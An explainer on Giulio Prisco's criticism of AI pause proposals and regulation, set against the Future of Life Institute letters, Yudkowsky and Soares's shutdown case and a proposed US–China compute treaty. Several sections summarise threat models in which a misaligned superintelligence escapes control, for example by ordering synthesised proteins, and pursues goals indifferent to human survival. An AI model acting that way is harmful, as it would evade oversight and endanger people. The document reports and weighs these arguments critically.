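# Giulio Prisco's criticism of AI doomerism, AI pause proposals and AI regulation

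## Who is Giulio Prisco, and what are they arguing against?

Giulio Prisco (born 1957) is an Italian futurist and writer, trained as a physicist, who opposes proposals to stop, pause or strictly regulate AI development. Prisco has made this case since spring 2023 in a newsletter, a podcast and magazine articles. They argue that careful developers who hold back would leave AI to less scrupulous ones, and that future AIs are humanity's rightful successors.

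Prisco usually argues against the Future of Life Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky together, though they asked for quite different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown. He expects that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, would kill everyone. Critics call such expectations "AI doomerism", the view that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who hold this view seldom use the term themselves, and a person can support a pause without holding it.

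### Career and publications

Prisco worked as a scientist at European research centres, including the particle physics laboratory CERN, and did analytical and experimental work on free-electron lasers. They then became a space systems analyst at the European Space Agency and later a senior manager in the public space sector, according to Mindplex (2024), an online science and futurism magazine. They went on to do consulting, much of it on virtual reality, before becoming a journalist.

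Alongside these jobs, Prisco held posts in the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to extend human bodies, minds and lifespans. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*, a scholarly profile from 2019, records that Prisco joined the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2002 and also served on the board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which began in 2004. By 2024 they were president of the Italian Transhumanist Association.

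In 2008 Prisco helped lead the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a self-described "UNreligion" that held its first large meeting inside the online game *World of Warcraft*. The Turing Church, which succeeded it in 2010, has no building, clergy or fixed creed. It consists almost entirely of online conversation about where science and religion might meet. Its name plays on the Church–Turing thesis, a principle of computer science named after Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. Its following is small, with 860 members in its Facebook group in August 2019. Prisco published their first replies to the pause letter in their newsletter and podcast, which are also called Turing Church.

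Prisco has also written three books. *Tales of the Turing Church* sketches a religion compatible with science. The World Religions and Spirituality Project dates it to 2018, but Prisco's author note dates it to 2020. *Futurist Spaceflight Meditations* (2021) argues for expansion into space. *Irrational Mechanics* (2024) imagines a future physics that would allow faster-than-light travel and the resurrection of the dead. Prisco makes the case against slowing AI in the shorter pieces.

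On 1 October 2024 Mindplex announced Prisco's appointment as senior editor. Prisco said on joining that they hoped to encourage "optimistic expectations" about coming changes in science and technology. The magazine, which published Prisco's later articles on AI policy, belongs to the ecosystem around SingularityNET, an AI developer. Prisco had already published the same opinions eighteen months before the appointment, so the job does not explain them.

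### Cosmism and extropianism

Prisco's reasoning draws on two older philosophies that most people in the AI debate do not share. Cosmism is a family of philosophies from Russia that hold that intelligent life is meant to spread through the universe and transform it. In *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, Prisco (2024) highlights the librarian and mystic Nikolai Fedorov, who proposed that science might one day bring back the dead, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, whom Prisco calls the father of the Soviet space programme.

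In 2009 Prisco worked with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on a modern version, the *Ten Cosmist Convictions*. It predicts that humans will merge with technology, develop sentient AI and mind uploading (the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer), spread to the stars, and build virtual worlds that can support sentient beings. Prisco calls sentient AIs "mind children", borrowing the term from the roboticist Hans Moravec. For Prisco, even God lies mostly in the future, as something that emerges from advanced civilisations. A person who accepts this picture will see sentient AI as part of the purpose of intelligent life, and will count delay in developing it as a loss in itself. Technology policy, by contrast, usually treats AI as a product with benefits and risks to its users.

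Extropianism is a libertarian and strongly optimistic form of transhumanism. It developed around *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More started in 1988, and a mailing list that Prisco found in the 1990s. Prisco recalls in the *Turing Church podcast* that members of the list discussed cryptocurrency and smart contracts long before either became mainstream. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a newsletter on the recent movement for developing technology as fast as possible, Prisco wrote that they had called themselves an extropian ever since finding the list. They also described themselves there as a "radical libertarian at heart", though more moderate in practice.

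Yudkowsky, now Prisco's best-known opponent, was on the same mailing list as a teenager and then held a position close to Prisco's. In Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), Prisco quotes an essay in which the young Yudkowsky held that humanity had one legitimate concern about the Singularity, the break in history that superintelligence would bring: "How do we get there as fast as possible?" Prisco prefers this view to Yudkowsky's later one. Yudkowsky's change of mind does not show which of them is right.

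### The pause letter

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model, days earlier. The signatories argued that the laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They warned of propaganda and job losses, and said unelected technology leaders should not decide such matters alone. They also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

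The signatories said the pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The pause was meant to cover only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. In *Let our mind children grow into their cosmic destiny*, published in Turing Church in April 2023, Prisco described the institute as calling for a pause in AI research, which is much broader than the actual request.

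During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for the design of advanced AI, with outside experts auditing compliance. The standard was high: systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In parallel, developers were to help policymakers set up

- regulators dedicated to AI, with oversight of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
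- watermarking and similar methods for telling real content from synthetic and for tracing leaked models;
- auditing, certification and legal liability for harm;
- public money for safety research, and institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption.

The letter does not say how a pause would be verified. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, partly fills that gap. The institute noted that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. It added that only a very small pool of developers could train such models. The institute also addressed the worry that other countries would catch up, replying that six months was too short for that and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable.

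The reply about catching up depends on the pause being brief, but the institute conceded in the same document that the governance work would take longer than six months. It hoped a pause would build the political will to finish that work. It cited as a precedent recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when scientists halted certain experiments and agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference on rules for resuming them.

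Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, advised on the text and signed it. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed it. Another signatory was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is relevant because Prisco often brings up China. The Future of Life Institute had counted 31,810 signatures by August 2026, and Prisco's was not among them.

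### Yudkowsky's case for a shutdown

Yudkowsky did not sign either. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the signatories had understated the danger and asked for too little.

The argument begins with how engineers build present systems. Training produces a vast array of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the system will do or what it is aiming at. Yudkowsky grants that an AI could in principle care about people, or about any sentient life. But nobody knows how to build that in, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect it to arise by luck. A superintelligence built with present methods would therefore most likely pursue aims that do not include human survival.

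The argument requires only a system that is very good at finding ways to bring about some outcome. Such a system would not have to hate people to harm them, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more matter and energy, and people, in Yudkowsky's phrase, are "made of atoms it can use for something else". It would not have to be conscious either.

Yudkowsky expects humanity to lose completely in a conflict with a very intelligent AI. He compares the contest to a ten-year-old playing the chess program Stockfish, or to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He also argues that the AI would not stay confined to a computer for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, and an AI could use such services to start building things of its own. This is the most speculative step in his argument. The article offers analogies and one possible route, but doesn't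 estimate how hard that route would be even for a very intelligent system.

Yudkowsky thinks the problem is so hard because engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from the first superintelligence that escaped control. He also thinks a laboratory might cross the critical threshold without noticing.

Yudkowsky counted more than sixty years between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and thought that making superintelligence safe, merely in the sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. A six-month pause looks trivial by comparison. Yudkowsky also saw no plan for making superintelligence safe. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the research on alignment (making an AI's aims match people's), and Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had no plan at all.

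The article called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed for any one system and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the article said, members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

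That last passage caused an uproar, and Yudkowsky added clarifications within two days. The article proposed that the allies should not back down if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate for a conventional attack on a data centre, but it did not propose a nuclear first strike. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

Yudkowsky wrote in the article that many AI researchers fear a catastrophe but carry on because others would continue if they quit, a point that matters a great deal to Prisco. Yudkowsky argued that the rest of humanity therefore had to step in and bind everyone at once, including China and the United States.

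### The 2025 book and the call for a ban

Yudkowsky restated the case at length with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call for an immediate halt to developing superintelligence. Their main additions to the case concern where an AI's aims would come from. Kraus (2025) gives a careful account of these additions in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal publication Lawfare.

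Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted". They also argue that training a system to succeed amounts to training it to want things, in the sense that a chess program that guards its queen and sets traps behaves as if it wants to win. But the system may not want what its trainers intended. Natural selection favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, yet it produced humans who crave ice cream. Training for helpfulness could similarly produce a system with odd drives, which people would discover only once it was acting in new surroundings.

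Kraus finds this vivid but unproven. AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can stop the process, run tests and make changes. Weaker AIs might also help to align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that techniques tested on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system that can. Kraus replies that they never explain why there should be such a sharp break between the weaker systems and the dangerous one.

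Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would win. Better security at laboratories and cheap models that monitor the powerful ones would hinder it, and visible accidents might push governments to act well before superintelligence arrives. Kraus still thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's and harder to dismiss, because refuting the near-certainty of doom does not show that slowing down is a mistake.

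The book's remedy is an international treaty under which states would monitor most high-performance AI chips and end any research that could lead to superintelligence. According to Prisco's Mindplex review, Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw the unmonitored possession of nine very powerful GPUs, and also the next research advance on the scale of the 2017 paper behind today's language models. Prisco and Yudkowsky are closer on the distant goal than their dispute suggests, since Prisco notes a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares accept that life from Earth, including superhuman machine minds, should eventually "go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder".

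The Future of Life Institute also went further in the autumn of 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement doesn't specify a number of months. The institute counted 134,015 signatures by August 2026.

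### Prisco's replies

Prisco has responded to these proposals, or discussed the future of AI more generally, in the following pieces among others:

- 1 April 2023 (recorded): Turing Church's *A conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, podcast
- April 2023: *Let our mind children grow into their cosmic destiny*, Turing Church newsletter
- December 2023: *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, Turing Church newsletter
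- 2024: *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, by Prisco for a journal of the Terasem movement
- 23 September 2025: *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, Mindplex
- 25 October 2025: Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025)
- February to May 2026: podcast conversations between Prisco and Gregory Stock, Max More and Natasha Vita-More

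## Why does Prisco think a pause or strict regulation would do harm?

Prisco's practical objection to a pause is that the wrong people would ignore it. Prisco also thinks that slowing AI would delay other technologies, and that politicians and the media spread fear of AI for their own ends.

### The "bad guys" argument

Prisco's first comment on the pause letter, repeated in the notes to Turing Church's *A conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, was a refusal to sign. If the good guys stop, they wrote, "only the bad guys will develop AI". Laid out in steps, the argument of April 2023 runs:

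1. A pause or ban restrains only the developers who obey it.
2. Armies, starting with China's, would carry on in secret. So would large companies, criminals and terrorist groups.
3. The most advanced AI would therefore end up in worse hands.
4. That would be more dangerous than carrying on in the open.

Prisco leaves the last step to the reader: "You know where this would lead."

Later versions of the argument change little. In the 2024 interview, Prisco called proposals to stop AI "ridiculous and even dangerous" because they would leave the technology to others, such as China and terrorist groups. The October 2025 Mindplex article adds North Korea, Iran and drug cartels, and adapts an old slogan against gun control to say that if superintelligence is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it. The slogan fits guns better because outlaws already have them, while a superintelligence would first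 have to be built.

Many critics of the letter made a similar argument in 2023. BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors, according to Fortune (2023). Henry Kautz, commenting on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, predicted that a moratorium would deprive American and European research of funding for years "while China kept charging ahead".

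People who want a halt largely accept the argument in the case where only one country stops. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute, estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

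But the best-known proposals applied to all sides. The 2023 letter called for a pause by all key actors, and Yudkowsky wanted no exception for armies. A reader commenting on a repost of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* suggested another approach, in which governments and laboratories would promise to shut down their programmes, but only if a critical mass of others did the same, so none of them would have to stop first.

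Prisco argued that AI work would continue in secret even if a worldwide ban were feasible. The strength of this argument against a verified agreement depends on how easily a developer could hide its work.

### Secret training and the chips it needs

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China, and they designed it on the assumption that the two would not trust each other. It would limit new AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them:

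- above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work;
- below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation.

To enforce the limits, member states would first find the existing AI chips, using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the few firms that make them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

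Prisco's four kinds of bad actor would fare very differently under a pause or strict regulation. Criminals and terrorists have the least chance of training a leading model, since that takes thousands of chips. They could more easily steal or download one, and in the 2025 article Prisco imagines them working from leaked code. This counts against Prisco's conclusion as much as for it, because the code would leak from the developers Prisco wants to speed up. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio defended the 2023 letter by pointing to the misuse of AI by "humans with bad intentions".

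A large company could afford the chips, but it would also need its staff to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough that governments could interview them and set up whistleblower programmes.

Prisco's second premise is most plausible for armies, because a state can build a hidden site, keep inspectors away from it and punish anyone who talks. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects as one of the main threats to their agreement, along with countries that stay outside it. They think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but may appear as governments grasp what is at stake, so the premise gets more plausible the longer governments wait.

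In the September 2025 review for Mindplex, Prisco raised the separate difficulty that one very smart person could make "spectacular algorithmic breakthroughs" with a single GPU, or with none. Training a leading model on one GPU is not realistic. An H100 running at half its peak speed does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need about thirty years to reach the forbidden level, and sixteen would need about two years.

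As a point about ideas, though, the objection is good, and Scher and colleagues concede most of it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or about two years of progress at the usual rate.

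Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Counting chips does not stop research done on paper, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and signs of unfamiliar methods in the training runs they monitor.

Prisco also asks who "the authorities" would be, and notes that they are not necessarily wise or honest. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Prisco does not make this comparison in the review, though someone who distrusts concentrated power has reason to worry about the companies too.

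Other weaknesses remain. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and a country that left the treaty could use its existing chips to advance quickly. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Prisco's account of a debate held that January, reports that Yudkowsky still favoured airstrikes on data centres outside a treaty, with the United States and China ready to carry them out. Scher and colleagues start with diplomacy and sanctions and leave the later measures vague. Prisco calls Yudkowsky's policy "radical" and "high-stakes" but says no more about it, although the danger of war is a better objection to a global ban than the risk that criminals would run secret laboratories.

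### China and the AI companies in 2026

In the April 2023 newsletter, Prisco asked, "Do you really think China would follow?" and treated the answer as obvious. It was less obvious by November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit China to anything, and the Chinese army could continue developing AI regardless. But it suggests that at least some people in the Chinese establishment share the fear that an agreement would have to be based on.

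China's ability to continue developing AI alone is also in doubt. Chinese laboratories have used advanced American chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A laboratory that depends on foreign chips cannot easily ignore a ban that its suppliers enforce.

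This hold over China may not last, and restrictions aimed at one country give it a reason to make its own chips. In December 2025 a member of Extropolis, a mailing list where Prisco also posts, circulated a report that a covert Chinese laboratory may have reverse-engineered the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If China can build these machines in quantity, Prisco's premise becomes much stronger.

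Companies have moved further from the role Prisco described for them. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter noted that over a thousand AI company employees had asked for the option of a slowdown. Their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in November with "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposes a general pause but wants outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

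These appeals partly support Prisco's argument. The signatories want governments to act because they do not expect companies to slow down on their own. But some of the people Prisco expected to evade a rule are now asking for one. Amodei's plan falls between a ban and full-speed development, an option Prisco's argument leaves out.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In an October 2025 article replying to the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, Prisco predicted that the call would fail, as the 2023 letter had. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also noted that Silicon Valley did not heed the 2023 letter. Prisco wrote that investors want profits, the Pentagon wants military superiority, and no Western leader will risk falling behind. Prisco compared asking them to stop to asking oil companies to give up drilling in an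 energy crisis.

That political forecast gives campaigners a reason to expect defeat, but it does not show that they would do harm by winning. Other critics focused on the statement's lack of detail. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that it did not explain how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The agreement from Scher and colleagues lends his reply some support, since it cites the statement and describes what such a prohibition could look like.

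The politics have also shifted a little. In a US poll published with Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that answer, so the figure should be treated with some caution. In September 2026, on the same day that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

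Prisco's alternative is to build a "good" superintelligence first, arguing that it could find and neutralise rogue AIs much as antivirus software counters viruses and nuclear deterrence counters nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always keep up. Biological weapons may be far cheaper to make than to defend against, and attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defence eventually wins.

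The plan also fits badly with Prisco's view that nobody can control a superintelligence. If he is right, careful developers cannot guarantee that it will be good, and it matters much less who builds it first. The "bad guys" argument is strongest for AI weak enough to obey its owners, but the 2025 statement concerns only AI that may be too powerful to do so.

### What a delay would cost

In the 2024 interview, Prisco predicted that AI would make "enormous contributions" to biotechnology, nanotechnology and expansion into space, and called this another reason to develop AI at full speed. He didn't estimate how much sooner the benefits would come or give an example of an advance that a pause would delay.

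In the January 2026 debate, Max More argued that everyone now alive is dying of ageing, and that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all mental tasks, could help to prevent this. If so, a delay would cause deaths, and the people who die waiting would gain nothing from a safer technology later. The argument is More's, but Prisco reports it in Mindplex with evident sympathy.

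How much weight this argument deserves depends on what stops and for how long. The 2023 letter would have held back only the largest new models, and for six months. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but they acknowledge that it would give up some benefits and might last for decades. Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI in 2023, asked the letter's signatories how they would know that it was safe to resume. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work, but nobody can say when those conditions would be met.

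A long halt would therefore do harm, and it is justified only if the danger from AI is large enough to outweigh that harm. Prisco does not compare the two. Their belief that future technology may resurrect the dead also weakens the point about ageing, at least for Prisco, since people who died during a delay might not be lost for good.

### Fear as a means of control

Prisco does not think the public alarm about AI is sincere. In the 2024 interview they said that mainstream culture, politicians and the established media stir up fear of AI, and of everything else, "just to control us better and steal more money from us". Prisco offered no evidence for this, but recommended *Intelligent Artificialities: Who Is Afraid of the Big, Bad AI – and Why* (2023), a short book by Stefano Vaj. Vaj is secretary of the Italian Transhumanist Association and Prisco is its president, so the recommendation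 is not independent support.

Events since 2023 do not fit the accusation well. Politicians who wanted to use fear of AI to gain control had a chance when the pause letter appeared, but Prisco himself complained in 2025 that governments had supported the letter only in words and had produced no enforceable regulations. The employees who asked in 2026 for a slowdown work for the companies it would restrain, so greed does not easily explain their request either.

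James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in Noema's *The politics of superintelligence* (2025) that predictions of superintelligence come from "particular corridors of power" and have little to do with scientific consensus. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, O'Sullivan says that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are building the systems they warn about. On this account, people who accept that superintelligence is inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. Prisco is open to the same criticism for calling attempts to stop superintelligence futile.

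Yudkowsky's case consists of claims about how engineers train AI and what a very capable system would do, and those claims are true or false regardless of who gains from them. A bad motive would matter if the public had to take somebody's word for the danger, because someone who profits from an alarm deserves less trust.

### Regulation short of a ban

Prisco's known objections to regulation are general. In the interview and articles discussed here, Prisco argues against bans and moratoriums but does not examine the provisions of any particular law, such as the European Union's AI Act or California's SB 53.

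The "bad guys" argument is much weaker against milder rules such as audits, legal liability and outside testing, because these leave careful developers in business. Such rules could still do the harm that Prisco fears if they slowed careful developers enough for a less careful rival to overtake them, so the size of the lead matters. If the American lead over China is six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a single wait of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would use up between a third and a half of it. Several waits in succession could use up all of it unless China accepted the same rule.

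Prisco does not oppose all oversight. The October 2025 article ends by asking for faster development alongside "international cooperation, and robust governance." It does not explain what the cooperation or governance would involve, or how governance could be robust without an authority that can tell a developer to stop.

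## Why does Prisco welcome AI as humanity's successor?

Prisco would oppose a ban on AI even if every army and criminal gang obeyed it. In the Turing Church podcast of 1 April 2023, Prisco argued that today's AIs are "our mind children in embryo" and that people must help them grow into a cosmic destiny that is also humanity's. Prisco called this a "more fundamental reason" than the practical ones. *Bats and bits* (2023), Prisco's article for a journal of the Terasem movement, makes the argument most fully.

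Prisco's argument is roughly that chatbots are early forms of machines that will be persons, and that the purpose of intelligent life is to spread among the stars, which machines can do but biological humans cannot. He concludes that a ban on AI would stop humanity's successors from coming into being and defeat humanity's own purpose.

Prisco takes much of this from other writers. The phrase "mind children" comes from the title of Moravec's 1988 book. The idea of a handover comes from James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis that the Earth and its living things form one self-regulating system. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock wrote that humans are about to pass "the gift of knowing" to new forms of intelligent being and should not be depressed by this, because "we have played our part". Prisco has quoted the passage repeatedly since 2023.

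Similar talk is now common among people who build AI. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated the guests, who all worked in AI, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

### Consciousness and free will

Prisco thinks a person must have both consciousness and free will. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, a definition Prisco takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. It has free will if it can make choices that the rest of the universe does not entirely determine.

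Prisco says they have never doubted that digital computers could be conscious, but they changed their mind twice about whether computers could have free will. At first they saw no obstacle, because humans are physical systems with free will and computers are physical systems too. Later they decided that free will depends on random quantum events in the brain. Engineers design digital computers to keep such randomness out, and if a bit flips by chance, the machine corrects the error. On this view, a computer might watch the world and imagine that it was making choices without ever actually making any.

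Prisco began to revise this view in *More thoughts on sentient computers* (February 2023), about five weeks before the pause letter. In the new view, which *Bats and bits* sets out at length, the past alone does not determine the future. All of space and time fits together at once, and each part constrains the others. Only the whole universe determines what you do, and your choices help determine the rest of it. Prisco thinks this leaves room for a kind of free will, for conscious computers as much as for people. Prisco also came to see computers as less predictable, since special hardware can generate truly random numbers and language models seem to work better with some randomness.

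The theory requires little for free will, since even a thermostat is part of the universe. Consciousness must therefore be what separates a person from a thermostat, but Prisco offers little argument that computers can be conscious. Prisco does suggest that children may learn to talk somewhat as language models do, by picking up which words people use in which situations. But a speaker might produce words this way without experiencing anything. At a colloquium that Prisco opened in December 2025, the philosopher David Pearce argued that present AI designs cannot bind many separate processes into one experience, and that machines could not become conscious without new physics.

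In *Bats and bits*, Prisco does not "rule out" conscious free agents on computers like today's, but he thinks future kinds of computer would suit humanlike minds better. His call to help our mind children grow does not include this qualification. If only new kinds of hardware can support a person, today's chatbots are not embryos of future persons, and a pause in training larger ones would not directly harm any future person.

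### The Turing test forecast

In the April 2023 Turing Church newsletter, Prisco also wrote that AIs would "very likely" soon pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds text conversations and tries to tell a machine from a human. Prisco expected that soon after that, "it will be difficult to deny that AIs are persons."

The first half came true within two years. In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They ran the test on two groups, one of undergraduates and one of paid online participants. Each judge spent five minutes chatting with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person. The programs won the judges' vote at these rates:

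| Program | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a humanlike character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without that instruction | 36% |
| ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without that instruction | 21% |

A program indistinguishable from a person would score 50%, so GPT-4.5 was more convincing than the real people it competed with. But it needed instructions to play a part, and five minutes is a short conversation. ELIZA's score is also a reason for caution, because nearly a quarter of the judges picked it over a living person even though it has no understanding of what it prints.

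The second half of the forecast has not come true, because many people still easily deny that AIs are persons. When the biologist Richard Dawkins published an article about Anthropic's Claude that started from Turing's test, one critic called it "The Claude Delusion", according to net.wars' *The soul in the machine*. Others, including an engineer and several chief executives, agree with Dawkins, but they are unusual enough to make news. In Turing Church's *Terasem Colloquium, July 20, 2025* (2025), which announced the event, Prisco wrote that people "must learn to see AI machines as persons" and would have to train themselves to do it, which suggests that AI personhood is not yet difficult to deny.

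In February 2023, Prisco wrote that passing the test "is not enough" for sentience, and they had called it obsolete in an earlier post. Resch (2023), in *More thoughts on sentient computers*, a reply to Prisco on the Extropians' mailing list, defended the test as the limit of what anyone can check about another mind. If no test of knowledge or understanding can detect a mind, it is hard to see what could. That is a fair reason to be careful before denying that a machine has a mind, but not a reason to be confident that it has one.

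### Spreading among the stars

Prisco next argues that machines will settle the galaxy and biological humans will not. In the July 2025 announcement, Prisco said that for the rest of this century people should send both humans and AIs to settle the solar system, and that in the long run conscious AI will take over and spread into the universe. In *Our grandchildren and mind children will see the Earth in the Martian night sky*, a newsletter from about March 2026, Prisco urged readers to accept this "with awe and joy".

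The physical side of this is quite plausible. Bodies need air, water and protection from radiation, and journeys between stars would take far longer than a human life. Software could travel in ways that bodies cannot. In a February 2026 conversation with Gregory Stock, the author of *Generation AI*, Prisco imagined AIs flying slowly to another star and building receivers there. Uploaded humans and other AIs could then follow as beams at the speed of light.

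It is less clear that the machines would want to go into space. Stock shares most of Prisco's optimism but expects advanced minds to turn inward, towards structures a few billionths of a metre across, because outer space would bore them. Prisco answered that some AI would always want an adventure. That may well be true, but a few adventurous machines would not make space the destiny of all intelligent life.

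The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made a different objection at the July 2025 colloquium, according to Prisco's edited summary in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025). Mizrahi thinks that exploration is valuable partly because it builds courage and perseverance in the explorers, and that people who hand it over to machines lose this benefit, just as moving heavy objects with a forklift doesn't make you stronger. Prisco would have to answer that the machines are "us", so nobody hands anything over. That answer depends on whether humans really survive in the machines.

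Even if Prisco is right about the stars, his argument counts only against a permanent ban. He guesses that biological humans will be gone in "a few million years", and a fifty-year halt is trivial on that scale. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the halt, also hope that superhuman minds from Earth will one day fill the stars. Prisco could reply that a temporary halt may become permanent. This is a reasonable political worry, but it makes his cosmic argument depend on the practical one.

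### How humans are supposed to survive

Lovelock expected machines to cooperate with people at first, because the machines would still need them, and later to leave people behind. In the 2024 interview, Prisco accepts most of this but thinks the machines "will take us with them".

Prisco thinks people could survive through their AI "mind children", at the least in the way ancestors live on in their descendants. Prisco calls this "good enough for me" but expects humans and AIs to merge. Humans will get AI implants, AIs will get parts copied from human minds, and the two will evolve together until nobody can tell them apart. In the 2024 interview, Prisco suggested that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, might begin this merger. Engineers would record large volumes of data from a person's brain and train something like a language model on that person's inner speech. Prisco thinks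 the result would accurately represent the person's "personality and essence", and that AIs could include many such models. In Prisco's view, humans and machines would conquer the universe "as one posthuman species".

In a conversation with Max More in May 2026, Prisco described "soft uploading", a form of uploading that does not need a brain implant. People leave detailed digital traces of themselves, from which a superintelligent AI may one day reconstruct them.

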